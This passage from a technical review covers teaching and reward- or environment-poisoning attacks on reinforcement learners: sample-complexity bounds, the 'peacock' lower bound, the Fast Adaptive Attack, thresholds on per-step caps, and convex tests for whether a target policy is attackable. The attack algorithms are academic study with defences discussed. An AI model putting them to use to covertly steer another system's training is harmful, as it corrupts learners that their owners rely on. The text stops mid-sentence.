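With a learner that never explores, the Level 3 factor is 1 and teaching takes on the order of SAH steps. At Level 4 the factor stays exponential even then, because the teacher cannot do anything about the environment's own randomness. (Software that can reset the learner to any state avoids the trip altogether.)

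The Level 4 bound leaves out the random draw of the start state, so if only one episode in ten begins at the root of the tree, the teacher may have to wait ten times as long. The formulas also assume that the learner takes its top-rated action more often than any other. With two actions and ε above 0.5, the learner takes its lower-rated action more often, so the teacher would do better to rank the desired action second.

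### The peacock environment

Zhang and colleagues construct an environment they call the "peacock" to show that no teacher can do much better in the worst case. It has a neck made of a line of D states, a tail made of a fan of S − D − 1 states, and a trap state that holds the learner until the episode ends. In each neck state, one action can lead to the next state, and all the others lead to the trap. At the end of the neck, the right action can lead to any tail state. In each tail state, every action leads to the trap, and the target action starts at the bottom of its row.

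The teacher needs A − 1 visits to each tail state on average, and each visit requires a new trip along the whole neck. Even if the learner already ranks the right action first everywhere in the neck, a Level 3 teacher needs at least

(S − D − 1) × (A − 1) × H × (1/(1 − ε))^D

steps on average. With 21 states, a diameter of 10, five actions and 20-step episodes, the tail has 10 states and needs 40 visits. A learner that never explores makes them in 40 episodes, or 800 steps. With ε at 0.1, they take about 115 episodes, or 2,300 steps. A Level 2 teacher could put the learner straight into the tail and finish there in 40 steps.

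This lower bound has the same form as the upper bound, with S − D in place of S, so the two match up to a constant factor unless nearly all the states lie in the neck.

For Level 4, Zhang and colleagues replace the fan with a binary tree. An action can lead to at most two states with probability 0.5 each, so a wide fan would force p_min to be small. In the tree, one action can lead to the upper branch and another to the lower, and the teacher must bring the learner to every leaf. At least (S − D)/2 states are leaves, which is enough to match the Level 4 upper bound in the same way.

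The trap accounts for many of the steps needed to reach the tail. With ε at 0.1 and 20-step episodes, one trip to the tail takes about 57 steps on average. If a wrong turn sent the learner straight back to the start instead, the trip would take about 19. Wrong turns probably set the learner back less in most real environments than in the peacock, so the bounds are a poor forecast for any particular environment.

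### Why random exploration makes teaching harder

At Level 2, exploration made no difference in the worst case, because the learner sometimes chose the target action by luck. Along a navigation path, exploration can only hurt, because the learner already ranks the right action first. Every departure from that choice is a mistake, and a single mistake can make the trip fail.

A learner without a teacher must explore, but random exploration can work very badly. Jin and colleagues describe a "combination lock", an environment that gives no reward until the learner has made a series of correct choices in a row. If the Q-table starts at zero, it stays there until the learner happens to get the entire series right. With ten choices, each among five actions, the chance of that is at most one in 9.8 million per episode. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023)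 uses the same example to show that a learner must adapt its exploration to what it has found, since otherwise it has to guess the whole combination at once.

If a teacher rewards the first correct choice, then the second, and so on, the episodes spent on each choice add up instead of multiplying. Even if every correct action starts at the bottom of its row, opening this lock takes 40 episodes with a learner that never explores, and at most about 67 on average when ε is 0.1.

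The learner that is easiest to teach in the worst case therefore might never find the best policy alone. A teacher who can choose the learner's settings would do well to turn exploration off. Random exploration is still popular in practice, according to *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022), which also identifies the kinds of environment where it is efficient.

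### The shortest lesson

NavTeach took 14 steps to teach the four rooms, but the best lesson takes only four. The robot's original preference for blue doors would have led it through the hall, the study, the kitchen and the pantry in turn, and the teacher could have demoted the blue door in each room as the robot left. No lesson can be shorter, because all four rows have to change. NavTeach took longer because it always sends the learner along the paths of its tree, even when the learner is about to visit the remaining states anyway.

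Simple algorithms find the shortest lesson efficiently at Levels 1 and 2, but Zhang and colleagues prove that finding it at Level 3 is NP-hard. A method that solved every Level 3 case in time polynomial in the size of the environment would also give polynomial-time solutions to a large class of problems that have no known ones.

The proof starts from the asymmetric travelling salesman problem. The task is to find the shortest route that visits every place on a map of one-way streets at least once, from a given starting place. The proof turns each place into a state with two actions, either of which can lead to any place that the streets allow. The learner starts out preferring the first action everywhere, and the target is the second. One visit is enough to teach a state, because the teacher can demote the first action if the learner takes it, or promote the second if the learner takes that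 instead. The Level 3 teacher then chooses the next place. A lesson is therefore a route through all the places, and a method that always found the shortest lesson would also find the shortest route.

The proof has a small error. It sets the episode length to the square of the diameter, which can be too short for the route. If every place has a street to every other, the diameter is 1, and the episode would end after one step. Setting the length to the square of the number of states fixes the proof.

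Walsh and Goschin had already found the same difficulty in teaching by demonstration, where the teacher must travel between the states it wants to show. They settled for a heuristic in which the teacher picks a set of useful examples and always goes to the nearest one it hasn't yet shown. In a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, the teacher took 63 steps to teach a learner when each of the taxi's actions works.

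NavTeach still matches the worst-case bound. The teaching dimension depends only on the hardest case, so an algorithm can waste steps on easy cases as long as it never needs many more than the hardest case requires. In the peacock, every trip ends in the trap and the next one has to begin at the start, so no teacher can do better than a separate trip for each visit.

### Comparison with unaided learning and demonstration

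Zhang and colleagues rank unaided learning as needing the most experience and demonstration the least, but the bounds behind this ranking use different units and apply to different goals.

In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved that an unaided learner using the best possible algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/δ² episodes to find a policy whose return is within δ of the best, when each reward lies between 0 and 1. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, still uses this rate as the baseline for tabular learners.

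*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that copies an expert's demonstrations. After watching N episodes, the learner's return falls short of the expert's by about SH²/N, so it needs about SH²/δ episodes to come within δ. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) lists this as both the upper and the lower bound for copying an expert that always acts the same way in a given state.

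The table converts all figures to steps. The example has 100 states, five actions, 20-step episodes and δ = 0.1. The figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Method | Goal | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided learning, best algorithm | Return within δ of the best | SAH⁴/δ² | 8 billion |
| Teaching by reward, every state easy to reach | Exact target policy | SAH | 10,000 |
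| Teaching by reward, Level 4 with D = 10, ε = 0.1, p_min = 0.5 | Exact target policy | SAH(1/((1 − ε)p_min))^D | 29 million |
| Demonstration by an expert doing the task | Return within δ of the expert's | SH³/δ | 8 million |
| Demonstration in states the teacher chooses | Exact target policy | S | 100 |

According to Zhang and colleagues, a reward teacher improves on unaided learning by a factor of H² in environments where every state is reasonably easy to reach. They compare HSA, for learning with the teacher, with H³SA/δ², which they attribute to the UCB-B learner. However, Jin and colleagues derive H⁴SA/δ² for UCB-B, and H³SA/δ² is the optimal rate. That rate also counts episodes, whereas HSA counts steps. When both are counted in steps, the gap is H³/δ². Part of this gap arises because the bounds for unaided learning allow the transition probabilities to change from one step of the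 episode to the next, which is a harder problem.

The difference in goals matters more, and it puts the teacher at a disadvantage. Suppose one state comes up in only one episode in 1,000. In 20-step episodes, a mistake there lowers the average return by at most 0.02, so a learner that aims to be within 0.1 of the best can ignore the state. A Level 4 teacher with an exact target must still teach it, and if that takes four visits and the teacher can't make the state more common, it has to wait about 4,000 episodes. The bound for unaided learning doesn't include the diameter or p_min, so for a large enough diameter the taught learner has the worse bound.

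If the learner, the goal and the stopping rule are the same, a teacher never has to slow learning down, because it can leave every experience unchanged. What matters is how much time it saves. Al Marjani, Garivier and Proutiere (2021), in *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes*, studied unaided learners that must identify the best policy exactly, with high probability. These learners have to move from state to state, so they cannot leave a state more often than they enter it, except for the one where they start. This limits which actions they can try and how often.

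Al Marjani and colleagues show that a bound on the steps needed grows in proportion to 1/(μ × Δ²). Here μ is the share of time the learner spends on its least-tried combination of state and action, and Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and another. A difference of 0.01 contributes a factor of 10,000. A reward teacher avoids this factor because it can make the difference between two actions as large as it likes, but it still has to get the learner to the rare states.

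Even in a tiny environment, travel between states can account for much of the reward a learner must give up while learning. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a two-state example in which the lower bound on this lost reward has a coefficient of about 2.6, compared with 1.4 when the calculation ignores travel.

The formulas do not show that demonstration needs less experience than teaching by reward. In the example, an expert doing the task needs 8 million steps, while a reward teacher needs 10,000 in an environment where every state is easy to reach. One reason is that the expert shows common states repeatedly and rare ones hardly ever. A teacher who can demonstrate in any state needs at most one demonstration per state, as *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) notes, and fewer if the learner generalises across states. But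 a Level 1 reward teacher, who can also choose states and actions freely, needs only S steps too.

When the learner must learn the target policy exactly, an expert who only follows that policy may never finish teaching it. In the four rooms, an expert who always takes the green door never enters the study or the pantry, so the learner never sees what to do there. A demonstrator could take a blue door to reach them, but the learner would then need a way to know not to copy that move.

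## Teaching when rewards are limited

NavTeach works only if the teacher can give any reward, and most teachers cannot. Users who rate a chatbot's replies have a fixed scale, and an attacker who changes rewards too much will be noticed. The limit may apply to each change, to the range of the rewards, or to the sum of all the changes. Some target policies can be taught under one of these limits but not under another.

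### A cap on each change

In the 2020 paper on adaptive reward poisoning by Zhang and colleagues, the environment produces a reward r at every step, the attacker adds an amount δ between −Δ and Δ, and the learner updates on r + δ. The attacker, who knows the environment and reads the Q-table, is a Level 4 teacher that can change each reward by at most Δ.

The goal also differs from NavTeach's because training never stops, so the attacker must keep the learner on the target policy, not just get it there once. The attacker tries to minimize the expected number of steps, over an endless run, on which the learner's policy differs from the target. An attack is feasible if this number is finite. The target can be partial, since the attacker may care about only a few "target states" and may accept more than one action in each.

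### Four thresholds

Zhang and colleagues prove four results about the size of the cap:

| Cap on each change | Result |
|---|---|
| Below Δ₁ | The learner ends up with the optimal policy, whatever the attacker does |
| Below Δ₂ | The attacker cannot hold the learner to the target |
| Above Δ₃ | A fixed rule, which ignores the Q-table, is feasible |
| Above Δ₄ | An adaptive rule, which reads the Q-table, is feasible and can be much faster |

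The first two come from a limit on how far the attacker can push the Q-table. Adding Δ to the reward at every step raises every return by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ), and subtracting Δ at every step lowers it by the same amount. No mixture of changes can shift a return further, so after enough training every entry lies within Δ/(1 − γ) of its true value. The proof assumes the conditions on exploration and learning rate under which Q-learning converges.

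Suppose the best action in a state is worth g more than the target action. The attacker can lower the first entry by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and raise the second by at most the same amount, so it cannot reverse their order if 2Δ/(1 − γ) is less than g. This gives

Δ₂ = (1 − γ)/2 × g

where g is the gap in the state where it is largest. Δ₁ has the same form, but uses the smallest gap between the best action and the runner-up in any state.

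For Δ₃, the attacker starts from the Q-table it would like the learner to have. It takes the true values and, in each target state, raises the target action by x and lowers the other actions by x. It then works out which rewards would make this table correct:

R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ × (expected highest entry of Q′ in the next state)

The first term has moved by at most x and the highest entry in the next state by at most x, so no reward changes by more than (1 + γ)x. To close a gap of g, x has to exceed g/2, and therefore

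Δ₃ = (1 + γ)/2 × g

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a gap of 1, Δ₂ is 0.05 and Δ₃ is 0.95. An attacker with a cap of 0.04 must fail, and one with a cap of 1 can succeed with a fixed rule. The theory does not determine what happens between the two thresholds, which differ by a factor of 19, or 199 at a discount factor of 0.99. Part of this range exists because Δ₃ is higher than some attacks need. For example, if the next state is not a target state, its value does not change, and a cap just above 0.5 is enough to close the gap. An attacker can find the smallest cap at which a fixed rule can succeed by solving an optimisation problem.

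Δ₄ has no formula. It is the cap above which the adaptive rule never wants to make a larger change than it is allowed.

Zhang and colleagues use the first two thresholds to suggest a defence of designing rewards so that the best action is best by a wide margin. For instance, multiplying every reward by ten raises both thresholds tenfold, which helps if the attacker's cap stays the same. Another defence is to change the learner. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) presents a version of Q-learning for settings where an adversary corrupts a small fraction of the rewards, and proves a lower bound that nearly matches the algorithm's error.

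Both safety thresholds describe the long run, so they do not apply to a teacher who can freeze the learner as soon as its policy matches the target, because the learner's table entries may be far from their final values early in training. If the starting table already matches the target, a NavTeach teacher has nothing to do, but a capped attacker may be unable to keep the learner's policy from moving away from it later.

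### Why a fixed rule can be slow

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the thresholds on a chain of five states with the goal at the right end. The learner can move left or right. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. If the learner moves left in the leftmost state, it hits a wall and stays where it is. The best policy is always to move right, but the attacker wants the learner to keep hitting the wall in the leftmost state and move right everywhere else.

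Only the leftmost state needs a change. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving right from there is worth 0.385, and hitting the wall once before moving right is worth 0.247. The gap of about 0.139 gives Δ₂ = 0.0069 and Δ₃ = 0.132. This gap is also the smallest on the chain, so Δ₁ equals Δ₂.

A fixed rule must permanently make "right" the better action in the other states, because that is the target action there. The learner therefore keeps heading for the goal and reaches the wall only through random exploration. Suppose it starts each episode beside the goal and has a textbook exploration rate of 0.1, so that it moves left on 5% of steps. Getting one state to the left takes 1/0.05 = 20 steps on average. From there it usually moves back to the right and has to repeat the earlier move, so getting each further state to the left takes 20 steps plus 19 times as long as the previous one. The three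 moves to the leftmost state take an average of 20, 400 and 7,620 steps, or 8,040 in all. On a chain of 12 states, the same calculation gives about 7 trillion steps.

In general, Zhang and colleagues bound the cost of the fixed rule by a multiple of L⁵, where L is the time the learner needs to try every action in every state. If the learner explores at random, L can grow exponentially with the number of states.

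An adaptive teacher avoids the wait by steering the learner as NavTeach does. It makes "left" attractive in the middle of the chain until it has taught the leftmost state, then makes "right" attractive again. A fixed rule cannot do this because it gives the same reward for the same move throughout.

### The Fast Adaptive Attack

The adaptive rule behind Δ₄ is the Fast Adaptive Attack. It works as follows.

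1. The attacker ranks the target states by their distance from the start, farthest first.
2. For the first target state that is still wrong, it sets a temporary policy. This follows the quickest route to that state, except in target states it has already finished, where it keeps the target action.
3. At each step, the attacker changes the reward just enough to give the learner's action the rank that the temporary policy requires.
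4. It cuts any change larger than Δ down to Δ.
5. When every target state is right, it uses the same method to keep them right.

If the cap never takes effect, the expected number of steps off target is at most

k × SAH/(1 − ε) + A/(1 − ε) × (A/ε)^k × D_ε

where k is the number of target states and S, A, H and ε are as before. D_ε is the average time that an exploring learner needs to travel between the two states that are farthest apart, if it prefers the quickest route.

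The factor (A/ε)^k arises because the route to one target state may run through another where the attacker has already taught the target action. That action may lead the wrong way, so the learner continues along the route only when it explores the right action, with probability ε/A. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, each such state can make the trip 20 times as long. Three can make it 8,000 times as long, and five 3.2 million times. The number of target states can therefore grow no faster than the logarithm of S, the number of states, if the total is to be polynomial in S.

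The travel time has to be polynomial too. In grid worlds it grows no faster than the square of the number of states, but in the peacock environment it grows exponentially with the length of the neck. The Fast Adaptive Attack is therefore still subject to the lower bound for Level 4 teachers.

The requirement that there be few target states is probably stricter than necessary, because the proof covers every order of the target states and doesn't use the farthest-first order. Its bound becomes infinite as the exploration rate ε goes to zero, yet Zhang and colleagues explain that when the learner never explores, the farthest-first order keeps finished states off the shortest routes to the nearer ones.

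### Experiments on the chain and the grid

On the five-state chain, the learner had an exploration rate of 0.1, a constant learning rate of 0.9 and a table that started at zero. Zhang and colleagues ran each attack 1,000 times for 100,000 steps and found by simulation that Δ₄ was 1.

| Attack | Cap | Average steps off target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule from the proof of Δ₃ | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack | 1 | 30.4 |
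| Fast Adaptive Attack, further optimised | 1 | 13 |

The 9,430 steps are not far above the 8,040 that the learner needs to wander to the wall.

The first two rows have different caps, so they do not isolate the effect of adapting, but two other results from Zhang and colleagues do. When they raised the cap from 0.1 to 1, the best fixed rule they could find improved only a little, while the adaptive attacks became far faster. When they gave every attack a cap of 2 on chains of 3 to 12 states, the time needed by the best fixed rule grew exponentially with the length of the chain, while the time needed by the adaptive attacks grew linearly, even though the number of target states also grew.

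With a cap of 0.1, the adaptive attacks did no better than the fixed ones. Both kinds still succeeded even though 0.1 is below both Δ₃ and Δ₄, so exceeding those thresholds is sufficient for success but not necessary. The advantage of reading the Q-table depends on the cap being large enough for the attack to use that information.

The "further optimised" attack treats the attacker's task as a reinforcement-learning problem. The state includes the learner's whole Q-table, the action is the change δ, and the penalty measures how far the table is from the target. Zhang and colleagues used TD3, a standard deep-learning algorithm for continuous actions, to learn a correction to add to the Fast Adaptive Attack. The correction saved 17 steps but took 5,000 training episodes of 1,000 steps each to learn. The approach makes sense for an attacker with an accurate simulator and only one chance to attack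 the real learner.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a 10 by 10 grid with two targets. Each target's actions form a path, so a learner that enters at the beginning is led through the rest of the target states. The Fast Adaptive Attack always starts with the farthest state, the top-left corner. For one target, this corner is the beginning of the path, and TD3 could hardly improve on the attack. For the other, it lies in the middle, and the attack took about 1,000 steps, compared with about 500 after TD3 optimised it. When TD3 did not start from the Fast Adaptive Attack, it never achieved all the target actions, on the grid or on the chains. They suspect that its random trials rarely led the learner to the remote target states.

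### Rewards that must stay between 0 and 1

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the range of the rewards, so the learner must see a reward between 0 and 1 even when the attacker changes it. They also let the attacker intervene only when the learner takes an action other than the target action. They prove that under these rules, changing only the rewards can fail, and so can changing only the actions.

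Their construction has two states and two actions, and fits the cleaning robot well. Episodes last two steps, the score is the plain sum of the rewards, and the average rewards are:

| | stay | move |
|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 0.25 | 1 |
| hall | 0.6 | 1 |

The target policy is to stay in whichever room the robot is in. A robot that starts in the kitchen and follows this policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

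Suppose the attacker can change only rewards. It can cut the reward for moving to the hall to 0, but it is not allowed to change the 0.6 for staying there. A robot that moves to the hall and stays there still earns at least 0.6, so moving first remains better than the target policy.

Suppose instead that the attacker can change only actions. When the robot chooses to move, the attacker can make it stay, and the robot earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 as before. The two choices now look equally good to the robot. The attack counts as a failure only because the target has to be strictly better.

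An attacker with both powers makes the robot stay when it chooses to move, and reports a reward of 0. Choosing to move then earns 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, which is 0.25 less than the target earns. This attack works in any environment where the target actions have positive average rewards, and the attacker needs to know nothing else about the environment. If the learner's total loss compared with the best policy grows like √T, where T is the number of episodes, the number of interventions also grows like √T. Rangi and colleagues show that no attack can do better in general, because one existing algorithm withstands any total change that grows more slowly than √T.

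If rewards have no bounds, changing rewards alone is enough to teach the chosen policy. In the example, a reward of −0.2 for moving out of the kitchen lowers the value of the alternative to 0.4.

The ban on changing the target action's reward matters as much as the limited range. A teacher who may set every reward can give 1 for each target action and 0 for everything else. This makes any target policy optimal in any environment, because each departure from it loses a point that the learner cannot recover. With rewards limited to between 0 and 1, a helpful teacher can therefore still teach any target policy, but more slowly, because it can no longer move an entry to any value in a single step. An attacker has a reason to avoid this method. In the kitchen example, it would have to add 0.75 to the reward at every step, for a total of 1.5 million over a million episodes.

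### A cap per step is not a budget

That sum is a third kind of limit, which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use in their 2026 paper. They call an environment attackable if an attacker can make the learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total of all changes grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average change per episode shrinks towards zero. A cap on each step doesn't require that average to shrink, and an environment can be attackable under one criterion but not the other.

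Suppose each episode is a single choice between "stay", which has a reward of 1, and "dock", which has a reward of 0, and the target is "dock". With a cap of 0.6 per step, the attacker can add 0.55 to the reward for "dock" and subtract 0.55 from the reward for "stay", which makes the reward for "dock" higher by 0.1. The attacker has to change the reward in every episode for as long as training lasts, so the changes total 550,000 over a million episodes. Zhang and colleagues would call this attack feasible, but it fails the 2026 criterion.

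An attacker without a cap can leave the reward for "dock" unchanged and subtract 1.1 from the reward for "stay" whenever the learner chooses it. If the learner does so 1,000 times in a million episodes, the changes total 1,100. This attack meets the 2026 criterion but breaks the cap. The attack in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also penalizes each non-target action and leaves other rewards unchanged. Its budget limits both the largest single change and the total.

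The total stays small only if the learner gradually stops trying the wrong action. The 2026 theory therefore covers "no-regret" learners, whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero. The Q-learner in the chain experiments is not a no-regret learner, because with two actions and a constant exploration rate of 0.1 it takes the wrong action on 5% of steps forever. If each wrong action adds 1.1 to the attacker's total, the total reaches 55,000 in a million steps.

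### When the environment itself resists

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d features. A table with one entry per action is the special case where each entry has its own feature.

Their test for whether a target is attackable is a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. It searches for new reward weights that make the gap ε as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

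- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's value exceeds that of every other action by at least ε.
- In those states, the reward for the target action stays exactly as it was.
- The weights at each step have a length of at most √d, which keeps the changes bounded.

The environment is attackable for that target if and only if the largest gap, ε*, is positive. If so, the attacker uses the new weights to set the reward whenever the learner departs from the target. Each departure then gives the learner less reward than following the target would, so a no-regret learner departs less and less often. The second condition means that the attacker leaves the reward unchanged the rest of the time. For the learner in the paper, the bound on the total change grows like T^(3/4)/ε*, where T is the number of episodes.

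If ε* is zero or negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the environment "intrinsically robust". This happens because actions share features. Suppose the target action, "dock", has a single feature with the value 0.4, and "stay" has the same feature with the value 0.8. With a weight of 0.5, their rewards are 0.2 and 0.4. Leaving the reward for "dock" unchanged fixes the weight at 0.5, so the learner can infer from its many experiences of "dock" that "stay" gives 0.4, and ε* is −0.2. If "stay" had a second feature of 0.6 that "dock" lacked, the attacker could give that feature a weight of −1. The reward for "stay" would then appear to be −0.2, and the attack would work.

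The label "intrinsically robust" applies to only one target policy, and another target in the same environment may be attackable. The proof also shows only that one standard no-regret algorithm, LSVI-UCB, resists every attack whose total change to the rewards is small. This is notable because LSVI-UCB has no special defences, but other learners could still be vulnerable. The result does not cover attackers whose total changes grow linearly with T.

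The idea comes from *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021), which has a similar test for problems with one step per episode. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and episodes can start in either room, the new version also reproduces the kitchen example of Rangi and colleagues, with ε* = 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. If every episode started in the kitchen, the target policy would never visit the hall, so the program would let the attacker cut the reward for staying there, and the same target would become attackable.

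Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also connect their gap to the per-step cap, with the equation ε* = 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ). This is the margin that the fixed rule of Zhang and colleagues achieves. It cannot be the best possible margin under a cap, because it is −0.034 on the five-state chain with a cap of 0.1, even though attacks succeeded there. The fixed rule also changes the rewards of target actions, which the program forbids. The equation therefore does not make Δ₃ a valid test of whether an attack with a small total exists.

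### Testing the prediction on benchmarks

Few real tasks are linear, so the experiments use a method called CTRL, which learns features that make a task approximately linear. The same task can come out as attackable in one run of CTRL and robust in another. For each of four simulated tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues collected 100 attackable and 100 robust representations and attacked a learner in each for up to 20,000 episodes. The targets included making Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, run backwards and making a car climb the wrong hill.

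To test each prediction, they checked whether the total change fell below a straight line fitted to its early growth, as it should in an attackable environment. They also checked whether the learner ended up behaving as the attacker wanted. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the outcome matched the prediction.

| Task | Attackable: total change | Attackable: behaviour | Robust: total change | Robust: behaviour |
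|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100 | 100 | 94 | 91 |
| Mountain Car | 100 | 98 | 92 | 88 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 97 | 95 | 93 |
| Frozen Lake | 100 | 98 | 100 | 93 |

The test is more reliable when it predicts that the attacker will succeed than when it predicts safety. In Mountain Car, 12 of the 100 learners in "robust" environments still adopted the attacker's behaviour, so the label does not guarantee safety.

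The experiment is more about representations than tasks. Half-Cheetah supplied 100 attackable examples and 100 robust ones, so the results don't show that the task itself is either. To get enough of both kinds, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues stopped some CTRL runs early and tuned the settings by hand. Some of the robust representations may therefore just be poor ones, with which a learner would be hard to steer towards any policy.

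Another test, on artificial environments with 20 states and five actions, measured how errors in the reward weights affect the sign of ε*. When the gap was larger than 0.1 in either direction, the program got the sign right at least 98% of the time at every noise level. When the gap was smaller, accuracy fell from 98% without noise to 60% at the highest noise level. Errors in the transition probabilities never changed the sign, but even small errors in the features often did. An attacker or defender who has to learn the features from data may therefore get the sign wrong even when the estimates are close.

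## Altering the environment once instead of step by step

NavTeach and the Fast Adaptive Attack need a teacher that reads the learner's Q-table before every override. A teacher that cannot do this can alter the environment instead. It calculates once a new set of rewards and transition probabilities that make the target policy the best one, then leaves the learner to train there. Any learner that reliably finds the best policy in an ordinary environment will find the target policy in this one. The teacher must know the original environment in full but doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm or settings.

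The fixed rules of the last section already alter the environment only once. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) formulates the search for the smallest such alteration as an optimisation problem, for changes to either rewards or transitions. The extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), allows both kinds of change at once. The teacher in both papers is an attacker who keeps the alteration small to escape notice.

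### The margin and the cost

A policy's score is its average reward per step over a long run. This equals the sum, over all states, of the reward the policy earns in each state multiplied by the share of time it spends there. For a learner that discounts, early steps count for more in these shares, and the score is the return multiplied by 1 − γ. The attack succeeds if the target policy's score exceeds every other policy's score by at least a margin m.

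The cost of changing one action in one state is

C_r × (change in its reward) + C_p × (total change in its transition probabilities)

The weights C_r and C_p set how much each kind of change adds to the attacker's cost. The overall cost can be the sum of these amounts, the largest of them, or something in between.

The theory assumes that every policy spends some time in every state. The four rooms with blue and green doors violate this assumption because the target policy never visits two of them. The robot's choice of actions in those two rooms doesn't affect its long-run average reward, so it couldn't learn what to do there from any margin in the score.

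### Why one-state differences are enough

With 100 states and five actions there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ policies, too many to compare each with the target. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only needs to check the policies that differ from the target in a single state. There are S(A − 1) of these, or 400 here. If the target beats each of them by m, it beats every other policy by m.

The reason is that a policy differing from the target in several states can always be improved by switching one of its actions to the target's. In a smaller environment where the learner can choose only between the two policies' actions in each state, the target is the best policy, since no single change improves it. The other policy is not the best there, so some single change improves it, and the only changes available are switches to a target action. Repeating such switches raises the score each time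 until only one difference is left. The policy at that point scores at least m less than the target, and the original policy scores even lower.

This also makes the size of each change easy to calculate. Suppose that following the target policy from some state is worth 5.0. Taking a rival action once and following the target afterwards is worth 5.8. A policy that always takes the rival action in this state, and otherwise follows the target, spends 40% of its time there. The difference between the two policies' scores is

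target's score − rival policy's score = 0.4 × (5.0 − 5.8) = −0.32

so the rival policy is currently better. For a margin of 0.1, the bracket has to be at least 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The value of the rival action must therefore fall from 5.8 to 4.75, and the attacker has to cut its reward by 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05.

The rival action's reward counts once in the 5.8 and not at all in the 5.0, so cutting it by 1.05 lowers the 5.8 by 1.05 and changes nothing else. The attacker can cut the reward of every rival action this way, in any order. If the attacker may not change the rewards of the target actions, these cuts are the smallest changes that work.

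How much time the rival policy spends in the state can matter more than the gap in value. If it spent only 1% of its time there, the margin alone would require a cut of 10 instead of 0.25.

### Changing rewards and changing transitions

When the attacker changes only rewards, the share of time each policy spends in each state stays the same, so the attacker can calculate it beforehand. Every requirement then becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The resulting problem is convex. It always has a solution because the attacker can lower the reward of each rival policy as far as necessary.

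An attacker who changes transitions makes the rival action lead somewhere worse. This is sometimes the more natural way to interfere. In warehouse stock management, for instance, transitions depend on supply and demand, which an outsider may be able to influence.

Transition changes are harder to plan because they also alter the visit shares. The requirements then contain products of unknowns, and the problem is no longer convex. It may also have no solution. For example, if every action in every state gives the same reward, all policies score the same wherever the actions lead. More generally, the attack is impossible if all the rewards lie within m of each other.

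When both rewards and transition probabilities can be changed, the better choice depends on how much the states differ in value. In their experiments, Rakhsha and colleagues weight reward changes by C_r = 3 and transition changes by C_p = 1, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the rival action leads to a room worth 2 more than the worst room, moving a probability of 0.5 from the good room to the worst one lowers the action's value by 0.99 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.99. The weighted size of this change is 1, because two probabilities change by 0.5 each. A reward cut with the same effect would have a weighted size of 2.97. If the rooms differed in value by less than about 0.67, the reward cut would be the smaller change.

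### Leaving the target actions untouched

The attacker makes only one set of changes when the learner receives the altered environment as a finished model and plans in it. If the learner instead trains step by step, the attacker has to alter an experience every time the learner takes an action whose reward or transitions the attack changes. If those actions include a target action, the attacker has to keep altering experiences even after the learner has adopted the target policy.

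Rakhsha and colleagues therefore add the condition that the rewards and transitions of the target actions stay unchanged. The learner then encounters altered rewards or transitions only when it departs from the target. Each departure loses reward in the altered environment, so a no-regret learner departs on a shrinking share of steps, and the average alteration per step approaches zero.

The number of departures is at most the learner's total loss divided by the margin, up to a factor and an additive constant. A wider margin therefore makes departures rarer but raises the attacker's cost for each one.

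*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of how much the rewards must change to meet this condition. There are two states, like the cleaning robot's kitchen and hall. Staying gives a reward of 1, moving gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The target policy is to move every time, and moving must be worth at least 1 more than staying. The smallest attack swaps the rewards, changing each by 1, so that moving gives 1 and staying gives 0. Moving forever is then worth 10, and staying once first is worth 9, which gives the required difference of 1.

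An attacker who leaves the reward for moving at 0 has to cut the reward for staying from 1 to −1, a change of 2. But the attacker makes this change only when the robot stays, whereas swapping the two rewards changes the reward by 1 at every step.

Leaving the rewards and transitions of the target actions unchanged also makes the joint problem convex, because it fixes the target policy's value and the share of time the policy spends in each state. The remaining constraints are linear, even when the transitions of other actions can change. The problem splits into S(A − 1) separate problems, one for each non-target action in each state.

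### Experiments on a chain and a navigation task

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks on a chain of four states, where the target policy was to always move right, and on a navigation task with nine states. In both, an action worked as intended 90% of the time, and otherwise the next state was random.

An attack on a planning learner could require much less weighted change if it altered rewards and transitions together instead of only one of them. The size of the reduction depends on the weights, which made a unit of reward change count three times as much as a unit of transition change. On the chain, an attack that changed only transitions became impossible once the margin was above 0.75. The joint attack also required much less weighted change when it could alter the target actions, as in the two-room example.

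They then lengthened the chain and measured the time in seconds to solve each problem:
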